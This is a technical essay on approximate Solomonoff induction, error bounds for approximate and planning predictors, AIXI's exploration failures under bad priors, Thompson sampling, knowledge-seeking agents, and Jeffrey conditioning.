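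Part of this gap may have causes other than poor prediction. Nobody told the models which machine or prior the researchers had in mind, so a model with a different but sensible prior would also get a low score. In a second task, predicting a program's output digit by digit, most of the mismatch concerned when the output would end. The median model gave a 44% chance that it would end before the first digit, which was impossible. Habits from chat formats may have caused this error. Even when Ozelim and Zenil ignored endings, 69 of 80 runs did worse than random typing.

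The models' changing answers are harder to attribute to an unusual prior. Each example in these tasks rules out some programs and never the true one, so the true program's probability cannot fall. A Bayesian predictor can still abandon a correct answer if a new example eliminates other programs that gave the same answer. The exact predictor lost one correct answer for every nine it gained, and always recovered. The models lost about one for every two they gained, with 6,545 losses and 13,702 gains. In 24% of the cases where a model had solved a task, it ended with a wrong answer. Ozelim and Zenil do not claim that these results rule out every possible prior, but the results are poor evidence for steady Bayesian updating.

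### Predicting the data and finding its source

A model can predict the next digit well without having identified the program that produces the digits. Zenil and colleagues examined this with a library of 11,250 simple programs. They showed each method the first 16 digits from one of 48 hidden programs and asked it to predict the next 64. The table gives average results. Guessing fifty-fifty would give a log loss of at most 1.

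| Method | Correct digits | Log loss per digit | Sources recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54% | 6.89 | 0% |
| Context tree weighting | 54% | 0.81 | 2% |
| Matching programs, equal weights | 75% | 0.70 | 17% |
| Matching programs, weighted by length | 65% | 1.81 | 10% |
| Matching programs, weighted by a separate complexity estimate | 72% | 3.19 | 38% |

The method that most often found the true source had a much worse log loss than the equal-weight average, which found it less than half as often. A method that weights one program heavily will be exactly right more often, but its log loss is high when that program is wrong. Weighting by program length also did worse than equal weighting on all three measures, so the universal prior's preference for short programs did not help on this set.

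The comparison is unfair to neural networks because the transformer had only the 16 digits to learn from, while the program-based methods had a library that contained the answer. The experiment therefore shows how much it helps to have the right hypothesis available, but it provides little evidence about networks trained on years' worth of text.

A language model might supply such hypotheses to an explicit mixture. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose six rules for each puzzle in a set of small coloured-grid puzzles. They multiplied a score for each rule's brevity by the share of grid cells it got right. This method spread probability more evenly than ordinary Bayesian averaging over the same rules, which they counted as an advantage.

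Solomonoff's theory probably explains little of the more even spread. Suppose that one rule gets all 75 cells in the examples right and an equally short rule gets 70. Barber and colleagues' formula weights the two rules 75 to 70. Bayes' rule, with ten colours and an assumed error rate of 5% per cell, weights them about 150 billion to 1. Barber and colleagues' brevity score also gives the longest of the six rules a weight of exactly zero, even if it is the only one that fits. They acknowledge that their method is not universal and that no scoring scheme can recover a rule that the language model fails to propose.

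### Knowing when not to answer

A predictor with the lowest possible log loss would give calibrated probabilities, which a user could rely on to tell knowledge from guesswork. The rate at which a model guesses when it is uncertain would not measure the accuracy of its probabilities, because that rate also depends on how its uncertainty affects whether it answers.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nothing, the model should guess, but if a wrong answer loses one point, it should decline, because guessing would lose 0.4 points on average. Two models with identical probabilities could therefore guess at very different rates if their developers rewarded guessing differently.

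Ozelim and Zenil examined the models' probabilities directly. After eight examples, the models gave the correct answer an average probability of 58%, compared with 99.9% for the exact predictor. They were also too confident in answers that the evidence did not support. When the examples had not yet settled a question, 31% of the models' wrong answers matched none of the programs in the set that fitted the examples.

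Later stages of training may make this worse. After a network has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ozelim and Zenil compared successive versions of two models on 120 tasks and counted how often each version abandoned a correct answer. For one model, the count rose from 9 in the original version to 39 after instruction training and 54 in the reasoning version. For the other, it rose from 35 to 60 and then 69. Two models are not enough to establish a general effect, but the argument that training leads to Bayesian averaging covers only the stage that minimises log loss, not these later stages.

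## How far an approximate predictor falls short

Even a well-trained network only approximates the Bayesian mixture it imitates, because its size and data are limited and its training stops before finding the best parameters. In October 2026, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng's *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* addressed imperfect training, which Genewein and colleagues had listed as an open problem. Its theorems describe how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds for an approximate predictor. A predictor that is very close to the mixture on average can still be very wrong on a particular source of data.

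### The approximation gap

Suppose we pick a world at random according to the prior and let it print a sequence. The approximation gap, η, is the average number of bits by which a real predictor's total log loss exceeds the mixture's:

η = average total loss of the real predictor − average total loss of the mixture

The gap is never negative, because no predictor has a lower average loss than the mixture.

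In the training set of 3,200 sealed boxes, a network that assigns 95% probability to a 0 after 01 loses 0.23 bits more than the best forecast on those sequences. Since 1,400 of the 3,200 sequences begin with 01, this mistake adds 0.23 × 1,400/3,200, or about 0.1 bits, to η. If only one sequence in a billion began with 01, the same mistake would add less than a billionth of a bit.

### The worst case

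Take a world μ with prior weight w. Li and Teng proved that a predictor with gap η has a total squared error in μ of at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The logarithm is the ideal predictor's own bound, up to a constant factor, and η/w is the price of approximation. A world of weight w contributes only a share w of the average, so η/w extra bits of loss there add just η to the gap. The predictor might offset some of this by beating the mixture in other worlds, but the proof shows that such gains cannot change the order of the bound. Under the universal prior, w is about 2^(−K(μ)), and the bound is of order

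K(μ) + η 2^K(μ)

For example, if K(μ) is 30 bits and η is 0.001 bits, the ideal term is 30 and the approximation term is about 1.07 million, leaving out constant factors. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the approximation term, so it would be about 1,000 in a 20-bit world and about 1 in a 10-bit world. To bring it down to 30 in the 30-bit world, the designers would need to reduce η to about 0.00000003 bits.

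Li and Teng also showed how a predictor can be this bad. In their example, the world is certain to print an opening to which the mixture gives a probability of only 2^(−30), and then 0s forever. The predictor is identical to the exact mixture except after this opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next N digits, as long as the 0s continue.

On average, the altered predictions add very little loss. The mixture gives the opening a probability of 1 in 2^30, and each altered prediction loses at most one extra bit, so the N alterations add at most N/2^30 to η. If η is 0.001, N can be 1,073,741. In the chosen world, however, the opening always appears, and the predictor makes all N altered predictions. Each has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of about 537,000. The ideal predictor's total in a 30-bit world is at most about 21, up to an additive constant.

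The construction works only if the opening is about as improbable as the world. If many other programs also print the opening, the mixture gives it a higher probability and the alterations do more harm. Li and Teng therefore used openings that encode their own length: m 1s, then a 0, then m more digits, such as 1110101 for m = 3. There are 2^m of these for each m, but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one opening has no description shorter than m bits. The mixture gives that opening a probability within a constant factor of its world's weight. Since m can be as large as we like, infinitely many computable worlds reach the bound. The constant depends on the reference machine, so the theorem does not guarantee that a 30-bit world on a given machine reaches it.

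The total error is still finite in every world, so bad predictions must eventually become rare, but that could take a very long time. In a 100-bit world with the same gap, the bound allows about 10^27 bad predictions. A camera that delivers four billion bits a second would need 10 billion years to deliver that many bits.

### The average case and changed proportions

If worlds occur with the probabilities the prior assigns them, approximation adds little error on average. Li and Teng proved that the average excess squared error is at most 0.69η, or about 0.0007 in the example, however long the sequences are. The altered predictor stays within this bound because its error of 537,000 occurs in a world with a weight of about one in a billion, and so adds only 0.0005 to the average.

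The proof uses the mixture's forecast being the weighted mean of the worlds' forecasts. Any other forecast has a higher average squared error, by exactly its squared distance from that mean. Averaging the worst-case bounds would not give this result, because each world would contribute w × η/w = η, and the sum over infinitely many worlds would be infinite. Different predictors can reach the worst case in different worlds, but no single predictor can reach it in all of them, because reaching it in one world requires the whole gap.

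An AI will usually meet worlds in different proportions from those in its training. Let C be the largest factor by which any world becomes more common. Alternators made up a quarter of the training boxes, so if half the boxes in use are alternators, C is 2. Compared with a mixture built for the new proportions, the predictor's average excess error is then of order

log₂ C + Cη

Even the exact mixture may incur the logarithmic term, which comes from having the wrong prior. The other term comes from approximation. With η at 0.001, a C of 2 makes the logarithmic term 1 and the approximation term 0.002, while a C of a million makes them about 20 and 1,000. When C is 1, the result is the average case. When the AI only meets one world, C is 1/w and the result is the worst-case bound.

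This result also weakens the common reply that the choice of reference machine hardly matters. Changing to a machine with a 100-bit interpreter can multiply some prior weights by 10^60. For the exact mixture, the bound depends on the logarithm of that factor, so it grows by only about 200, which is negligible over a long sequence. For an approximation with a gap of 0.001 bits, the bound rises to about 10^57, which is too large to support the reply.

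### One world, and the situations within it

The most accurate model of reality has to predict our world well, and a good average over hypothetical worlds does not guarantee that. The theorem does not establish whether the approximation does well there. It proves only that a small gap does not rule out something like the altered predictor, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce anything so strange.

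The obvious response is to train on data from our own world, as the builders of language models do. Suppose a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from a family of worlds that the designers care about. If the predictor has a gap of η on the combined data, its average excess error within that family is of order log₂(1/λ) + η/λ. If λ is 1% and η is 0.001, that is about 7. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add real data to data from random programs, and to keep training on some of the original data when adapting a model to a new task.

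I think this is the best defence of approximation, but it implies that much of the accuracy comes from the choice of data rather than the universal prior.

The designers also have to know in advance which family matters. The bound is an average over that family, so the predictor can still do badly on a rare member.

Rare situations within a familiar world raise the same problem. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proved that when a sequence begins in a way that had probability p in training, a predictor with a training gap of η can have a gap as large as η/p over the rest of the sequence. If an emergency occurs in one training sequence in a million, a training gap of 0.001 bits allows 1,000 bits of extra loss after the emergency begins. Suwandi's main results concern agents, whose own actions can lead them into such situations.

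Li and Teng suggest two changes to training that would give more protection in rare worlds. If the training data carry category labels, designers can minimise the excess loss in the worst category instead of the overall average. They can also square each sequence's total log loss before averaging, so that rare, large losses count for more. Squaring replaces η/w in the bound with its square root, although η then measures a gap in squared loss, and it adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. The best predictor by this measure is generally no longer the Bayesian mixture, so designers who want this protection may have to aim at something other than Solomonoff's ideal.

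### Choosing a single hypothesis

A designer who cannot average over many programs might use the minimum description length principle to pick the single program with the lowest sum of length and log loss. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that the chosen program's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true source is among the hypotheses, but with error bounds exponentially worse than those for averaging over the programs. According to *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, the bound is of order 1/w instead of ln(1/w), where w is the weight given to the true source. For a weight of 2^(−30), that is about a billion instead of 21.

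Those results assume a perfect search. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied searches that find only a nearly optimal hypothesis. They multiplied program length by a factor λ, which here sets how heavily the score penalises complexity. If λ is at least 1 and the search always gets within s bits of the best score, the total squared error is finite, with a bound of order λ 2^(s/λ)/w. When λ is 1, raising s from 0 to 10 makes the bound about 1,000 times larger.

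When λ is below 1, the guarantee fails. Suppose λ is 1/2 and a fair coin has produced 1,000 digits. The coin-flipper hypothesis scores about 1,000. A program that stores the digits is typically about 1,000 bits long and has zero loss on them, so it scores about 500 and the search prefers it. This program then predicts one outcome of the next toss with certainty, and the search can choose another program of this kind after every toss.

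A search that gets within a fixed percentage of the best score has no guarantee, whatever the value of λ. For example, on a run of coin tosses with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, a hypothesis that always gives 1 a 55% chance has a loss only 0.7% higher than the true hypothesis, so a search with a 1% tolerance could keep it forever. A search with a tolerance of ten bits would rule it out after about 1,400 tosses.

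### Can anyone measure the gap?

The same difference between a fixed amount and a percentage matters for η, which is a total in bits over a whole sequence. If a network loses 0.001 bits more than the mixture on every digit, the gap reaches 1,000 bits after a million digits.

Suwandi used a version of Putnam's argument to prove that no single computable predictor can keep η bounded as sequences get longer. But if the predictor's diagonal sequence has a weight of 2^(−1,000), the proof does not imply any gap until the data exceed 10^301 digits. Limited memory is a more practical problem. If a source prints a random digit and then repeats it, a predictor that no longer has the first digit in memory incurs one extra bit of loss on the second, and training cannot remove that loss.

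Limited training data also add to the error. Li and Teng proved that the data's contribution to the expected squared error shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For 40 tosses of a fair coin, the proof guarantees nothing useful until the training set has more than 10^24 sequences. Unlike the expected squared error, the expected value of η can be infinite, because a network might give zero probability to something missing from its training data by chance.

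Researchers can measure how far a predictor falls short on artificial tasks where they know the exact Bayesian answer. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) showed small transformers some of the pairs in a random one-to-one matching of 20 symbols and had them predict the next symbol's partner. There are 2.4 × 10^18 such matchings and the training set contained only 100,000, so memorising them could not help. On average, the predictions came within about 0.001 bits of the exact answer. But success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), a network learned to invert permutations perfectly, but one that had to combine this with modular arithmetic got only 18.6% of answers right.

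Nobody knows the exact answer for ordinary text, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Researchers estimate the lowest achievable loss by fitting a curve to the losses of models of different sizes and extending it, so the estimate depends on the curve they choose. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), one standard formula implied a substantial minimum loss on computer code, while another implied a minimum near zero.

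*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives figures for recent text. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.481 bits per byte, and the fitted minimum was 0.458. Over a million bytes of text, the gap between the model and the mixture would be about 24,000 bits if the mixture's loss were that fitted minimum, or about 480,000 bits if the true minimum were zero. Both gaps are millions of times larger than the 0.001 bits in the worked example, where the bound already allowed a million errors.

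## Choosing actions from the model

The error bounds for approximate predictors assume that predictions don't affect the data. When an agent uses a predictor to choose actions, those actions affect the data it sees next. The agent also has to predict what would happen if it acted differently.

### AIXI's formula

AIXI works in steps. At step k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an input eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. Hutter defines its choice at step k as the action aₖ that attains the first maximum in

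max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term, ξ, is the universal prior adapted to a world that responds to actions:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−length(q)) over all programs q that output e₁…eₘ when they receive a₁…aₘ

Each program q is a candidate model of the world. It reads one action at a time and prints the agent's next input, so its output can't depend on actions the agent has yet to take. At step k, the sum excludes programs that would have printed different inputs from those the agent has already received.

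The term before ξ adds up the rewards from now until step m, the last step the agent plans for. Each Σ averages over the possible next inputs, and each max picks the best action. Because the sums and maxima alternate, each planned action can depend on the inputs received before it. Hutter considered m the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

For example, suppose the sealed box has two buttons. The green button gives half a point every time. The red button either always gives one point or never gives any. Two programs describe these possibilities. The one in which the red button gives points is two bits longer, so it has a probability of 20% and the other has 80%.

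With one step left, red is worth 0.2 points on average and green is worth 0.5, so AIXI presses green. With ten steps left, it can try red once and return to green if red pays nothing:

- green throughout: 10 × 0.5 = 5 points
- red first: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (0 + 9 × 0.5) = 5.6 points

AIXI now presses red. In its formula, the value of an experiment includes the benefit of the better choices that the result makes possible, with no separate rule for curiosity. In this example, trying red is worthwhile whenever more than four steps remain, because the odds against red are 4 to 1.

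### Actions the agent never takes

Suppose the program in which red gives a point is seven bits longer than its rival instead of two. The odds against red become 128 to 1, and trying it is worthwhile only with more than 128 steps to go. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead will press green forever. Both programs predict half a point for every green press, so the evidence never changes their weights. If red does give a point, the agent predicts every input it receives correctly, but it earns half of what it could and remains 99% sure that red doesn't.

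A passive predictor doesn't have this problem, because it can check every prediction it makes against the data. Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth for the actions it takes. He pointed out that its choices will converge to the best ones only if its predictions for the actions it doesn't take also converge, and that in some relevant worlds those predictions don't.

Suwandi gives a small example in which a model has an approximation gap η of exactly zero. The training data contain only a safe action, which gives one point half the time. Another action would give one point 90% of the time, but the model gives this a probability of 10%. An agent that plans with the model keeps choosing the safe action and gets an average of 0.4 points less per choice than it would from the other action.

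Two of Hutter's examples show that no agent can have a guarantee like the predictor's regret bound. In one, the first action leads to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, and nothing indicates in advance which action is the good one. Both versions of this world have short programs, and any first action leads to a reward of 0 forever in one of them. In the other example, only one action out of a very large number gives a reward. If a 30-bit code specifies that action, an agent may need about a billion attempts to find it. A passive predictor that watched someone enter the code repeatedly would have a total loss of only about 30 bits.

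Hutter still expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer steps, and called this his main claim. He proved the weaker result that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in at least one.

### Priors that stop exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly AIXI can behave with an unlucky choice of reference machine. They start with any universal mixture ξ and any computable course of action, such as always doing nothing. They then define a world that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent keeps to this course, but gives no reward from then on if the agent ever departs from it. Finally, they construct a new prior that gives this world a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of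 ε/2, where ε is small. The new prior is still universal because every computable world keeps some weight.

If ε = 0.01 and rewards are scaled so that an agent can get at most 1, the threatening world has about 99% of the total weight. This share never changes while the agent stays on course, because both parts of the prior make the same predictions. Leaving the course gives an expected reward of at most 0.0099, since only the remaining 1% allows any reward afterwards. AIXI therefore stays on course as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic.

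In one of their examples, the agent earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly, and the prescribed course gets every third digit right. AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. The threat fails only if the agent looks just one step ahead, because it then ignores any later punishment.

The same prior does almost no harm to a passive predictor. It gives the original mixture a weight of 0.005, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed the original mixture's by at most about 7.6 bits. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that a passive Bayesian learner can overcome the biases in its prior with enough data. But an agent that chooses its own data may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior. This seriously weakens the common reply that the choice of reference machine stops mattering as data accumulates.

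Leike and Hutter construct another prior for agents with a fixed lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with a random key before passing them to the simulated world. All sequences of actions then lead to the same predictions, so every possible behaviour is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, from acting.

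These results also undermine the proofs of AIXI's optimality. Leike and Hutter prove that *every* way of acting is Pareto optimal across all computable worlds. If a rival does better in some world, it must at some point choose a different action. Another computable world produces the same inputs up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the original choice and 0 forever after the rival's, so the rival does worse there.

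Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable worlds, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. If the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

A defender of AIXI can say that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that it should count as unnatural, but requiring a short interpreter may not exclude it. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the original machine's programs with only a few extra bits each, and the interpreter in the other direction need not be much longer if the prescribed course of action is simple.

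I doubt that an ordinary programming language contains a threat this severe. But the red button involves only a difference of seven bits and an agent that looks ten steps ahead, with no rigged machine. So AIXI can stop exploring while it is still wrong, even with quite ordinary priors. A Bayesian agent does converge to the best behaviour, however, if it can always recover from its mistakes, its next input depends only on the current state and action, and its planning horizon grows without limit.

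### Thompson sampling

One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a single hypothesis at random, according to the current weights, and acts as if it were true. It does this for roughly as long as it can usefully plan ahead, then updates the weights and picks again. With the two buttons, each draw has a 1 in 129 chance of picking the hypothesis that red pays, so the agent eventually presses red and learns whether it does.

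Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's future reward and the best possible shrinks to zero. This holds for any prior that gives the true world some weight, so a dogmatic prior can only delay learning. If the agent can recover from its mistakes and values future rewards in a suitable way, its average loss per step also shrinks to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents Thompson sampling as a way to reduce AIXI's failures under bad priors.

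Leike and colleagues warn against reading too much into this guarantee. Once an agent falls into a trap, no better action is available, so whatever it does counts as optimal. An agent with this guarantee even has to enter every trap, in case one contains a large reward.

Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose one button always gives 0.99 points, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 point while the rest give nothing. Thompson sampling tries about 500 buttons on average before it finds the best one, and then needs about 50,000 more presses to make up the loss. A Bayesian agent with a short enough horizon would keep pressing the 0.99-point button.

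Thompson sampling is also designed to gain reward, not accuracy. Suppose a third button gives no reward but lights up the inside of the box. The agent has no reason to press it, because it acts as if its sampled hypothesis were certain, which would leave nothing to learn from looking. The agent could therefore act almost perfectly, as measured by reward, without ever finding out what the box contains.

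### Agents that seek knowledge

The agents closest to an AI built for accuracy seek knowledge instead of reward. Laurent Orseau introduced them, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that their programs differ from the reward-seeking Bayesian agent's only in the utility function. *AIXIjs* argues, as one motivation for these agents, that knowledge is an objective quantity once designers have fixed the hypotheses and the prior, whereas rewards are arbitrary.

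There are two main ways to measure knowledge. An entropy-seeking agent values inputs that are hard to predict. An information-seeking agent values the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. We can see the difference by adding a blue button to the earlier example of the 20% and 80% hypotheses about the red button. The blue button pays nothing and displays a random digit, 0 or 1.

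| Button | Expected reward | Entropy of the result | Expected information about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Red | 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Blue | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An information-seeking agent presses red and settles the question, while an entropy-seeking agent keeps pressing blue because the digits never become predictable. Leike and Hutter describe this kind of distraction by noise as the entropy-seeking agent's weakness in random worlds. They also report that an information-seeking agent eventually learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, whereas AIXI generally doesn't.

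An agent of this kind has no reason to prefer useful facts to useless ones, or to avoid an experiment that destroys something valuable. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp is a compromise. It seeks information for a while whenever the amount it could expect to gain is above a threshold, which falls over time. Otherwise it maximises reward as AIXI does. If the planning horizon grows slowly enough, BayesExp's average shortfall in expected reward goes to zero on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that it must sometimes explore by taking actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to lose a lot of reward.

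### What a program can approach

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a variation on Putnam's argument to prove that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, a second program, acting as AIXI's environment, could run it and give no reward as long as AIXI took the actions the first program calculated. Once AIXI departed from them, the second program would give a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing to take the calculated actions. But the mixture gives this environment some positive weight, and a departure is worth at least that much, so AIXI would eventually depart, and the first program would have calculated the wrong action.

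AIXI as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite future is not even limit-computable on some reference machines. Leike and Hutter identify two causes. The first is that when the estimates for two actions keep getting closer together, no finite calculation can show whether they will end up exactly equal. The second is that the original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end, which brings back the problem of programs that stall. The definition also makes the agent strangely prefer an action that gives 0.01 points and lets the world continue over one that gives 1 point and ends the world.

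The designers can solve both problems by counting every reward as it arrives and accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. Leike and Hutter prove that this version of AIXI is limit-computable. The same is true of information-seeking agents that come within ε of their best value, and of a modified BayesExp.

Like the ideal predictor, limit-computable agents can't guarantee a good answer by a deadline. The ε measures how far an agent falls short of the best value according to the mixture. With a dogmatic prior, an agent within ε of AIXI can therefore be as far from the best behaviour in the real world as AIXI is.

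### Planning with an approximate model

A working agent plans with an approximation, such as the context trees of MC-AIXI-CTW or a neural network. Li and Teng's bound for passive prediction has an approximation term of order η 2^K, where K is the complexity of the true world. Suwandi extended it to agents, and the term becomes

κ η 2^K

The new factor, κ, measures how far the agent's behaviour differs from the behaviour that produced the training data. It is the largest factor by which any situation becomes more common when the agent follows its own plan. A situation here means everything that has happened so far and the next action.

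For example, suppose the robots that collected the training data turned left at a certain junction in one run out of 1,000, and the new agent always turns left there but otherwise behaves as they did. Then κ is 1,000. A second such junction on the route raises κ to a million. In a 10-bit world with η at 0.001 bits, the passive approximation term is about 1, and a κ of 1,000 raises it to about 1,000.

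Suwandi proved that infinitely many computable worlds reach this bound, up to a constant factor, each with its own badly chosen predictor. Restricting the predictors to computable ones does not prevent this. Like Li and Teng's theorem, this result does not mean that ordinary training will produce such predictors. The theorems cover only agents with a finite horizon whose predicted probabilities add up to 1, so they do not apply directly to AIXI.

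The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. Suppose one building in 1,000 has a flooded basement, and the training robots went down to the basement in one run in 100. A new robot that always goes down is now in a flooded building. On the stairs, it has seen nothing that distinguishes this building from any other. When it predicts what lies at the bottom, it is in a situation that occurred in one training run in 100, so the factor is 100. Once it has seen the water, it makes its next predictions in a situation that occurred in one run in 100,000, so the factor is 100,000.

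In general, the factor is the rarity of the actions multiplied by how much the evidence so far has raised the probability of the true world. If all worlds look alike until the last prediction, the evidence hasn't raised that probability, so the factor is just the rarity of the actions. If the agent can identify its world early and then takes a rare action, the rarity of the world and the rarity of the action both increase the factor.

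Planning makes matters worse because it favours actions whose value the model overestimates. In another of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes 20 left-or-right choices, which allow about a million routes, and may receive a point at the end. The model predicts the correct chance of a point for every route except one, which it puts at 75% when the true chance is 25%. Every other route has a 50% chance. The training robots choose at random and almost never take the exceptional route, so η is less than a millionth of a bit. But the planner compares all the routes and selects the one with the highest predicted value, which is the one the model gets wrong.

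An agent that keeps learning from its own experience can correct an overestimate like this by acting on it, provided that it survives. An underestimate lasts longer because the agent avoids the action and never sees the evidence that would correct it.

When a plan includes something that never occurred in training, κ is infinite and the bound is useless. Suwandi therefore proved another bound for the predicted value of a plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any factor c that designers choose, the error is at most the probability of entering a situation that is more than c times as common under the plan as in training, plus √(0.35 c η). If c is 100, η is 0.001 and the plan enters such situations in 1% of runs, the error is at most about 0.2, which is large for such a small η. Designers can reduce the error by collecting data on the actions the planner is likely to choose, but they first have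 to know which actions those are.

### What decision theory adds to accuracy

Decision theory can improve a model by selecting which data to collect. One press of the red button distinguishes two hypotheses that a lifetime of green presses would not, and an agent can decide whether to press it by comparing the expected utility of doing so with that of its other options. An agent that can run experiments can therefore learn things that a passive predictor with the same prior might never learn.

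Otherwise, decision theory takes the agent's probabilities as given. When the odds against red are 128 to 1 and the agent looks ten steps ahead, pressing green is correct by its own standards, and nothing in the calculation reveals that the odds are wrong. An information-seeking agent with the same prior and update rule presses red immediately. The two agents' models differ in accuracy because their designers gave them different utilities, and expected utility theory leaves that choice to the designers.

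## How experience becomes evidence

In all the designs described so far, observations reach the agent as definite symbols. The agent then conditionalizes, which means that its new probability for any claim A is its old probability for A given the evidence E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E)

Conditionalizing on evidence E makes E certain, because the probability of E given E is 1. That causes no trouble when E is a digit on a tape. It is much harder to say what E should be when a person looks out of a window, and some critics argue that formal Bayesian reasoning cannot answer that question. They think the hard part of learning from experience is arriving at a proposition to put into the formula.

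*Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz, 2018) gives the example of seeing rain and a stream of water running down the street. The sight alone does not rule out that the stream is vodka, that a film crew is making the rain, or that the window is a sophisticated screen. Someone who conditionalized on "it is raining" would give all these far-fetched possibilities a probability of zero, and even seeing the film crew pack up its hoses could not then raise it.

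Philosophers in the empiricist tradition answered that the certain proposition is about appearances, such as "it looks to me as if it is raining". The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, objected that people often cannot state a proposition that captures what they learned. In one of his examples, a listener hears a record of Shakespeare read by an actor who is equally likely to be Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and becomes about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound justify this, but the listener can't describe them and wouldn't recognise a correct description. Jeffrey concluded that the senses do not deliver observation sentences to the mind.

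### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's alternative lets an experience change probabilities without making anything certain. His best-known example is a glimpse of a tablecloth in a badly lit room. Suppose a guest thinks beforehand that the cloth is green with a probability of 30% and blue with a probability of 70%, and the glimpse changes these to 60% and 40%. In general, an experience gives new probabilities x₁, x₂ and so on to a list of claims E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Jeffrey's rule then gives the new probability of any other claim:

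P_new(A) = P_old(A | E₁) x₁ + P_old(A | E₂) x₂ + …

Suppose the guest gives a probability of 0.9 that the cloth came from Lisbon if it is green, and 0.2 if it is blue. Before the glimpse, the probability of Lisbon was 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. If the glimpse had made green certain, the rule would have given 0.9, the same as conditionalizing on green.

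The ordinary laws of probability always let the guest calculate P_new(A) by multiplying each new conditional probability P_new(A | Eᵢ) by xᵢ and adding the results. Jeffrey's rule uses the old conditional probabilities instead, so it follows from those laws only if the experience has left these probabilities unchanged. If the glimpse also showed a lace edge typical of Lisbon, the probability of Lisbon given green would rise above 90%, and the guest would need a longer list that separates lace-edged cloths from plain ones. Jeffrey accepted that his rule has no justification when the experience changes the conditional probabilities.

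### The input problem

The rule takes the 60% and 40% as given. In letters to Jeffrey in 1957, Rudolf Carnap asked where such numbers come from. Carnap had considered a similar rule but gave it up because he couldn't answer this question. Philosophers now call it the input problem: what determines which claims' probabilities an experience should change directly, and what the new probabilities should be?

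Without an answer, the rule allows almost anything. If the guest glimpses the cloth and becomes 95% sure that Johannes Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe, Jeffrey's rule adjusts the guest's other beliefs to fit. When there are only finitely many possibilities, the guest can list each one separately, and the rule then permits any new probabilities for those that started above zero. Jeffrey remarked that using such a fine list amounts to starting again from scratch. He agreed that there are standards for what a chemist should believe after looking at litmus paper, but his rule does not include them. Schwarz argues that the rule may therefore add nothing to the requirement that probabilities be consistent.

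Schwarz's post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues that the probabilities someone holds after an experience should depend on the ones they held before it. For example, a guest who has just heard from the host that all the tablecloths in the house are blue should not move to 60% green after this glimpse. The post therefore rejects the simple answer of attaching fixed numbers to each type of experience, which would make this glimpse always lead to 60% and 40%.

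Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that an experience determines the factor by which the odds change, not their final value. The guest's odds on green went from 3:7 to 6:4, so the glimpse multiplied them by 3.5. The same glimpse would move a guest who started with a 1% probability of green to only about 3.4%. The result therefore still depends on what the guest believed before. Two experiences also have the same combined effect whichever comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

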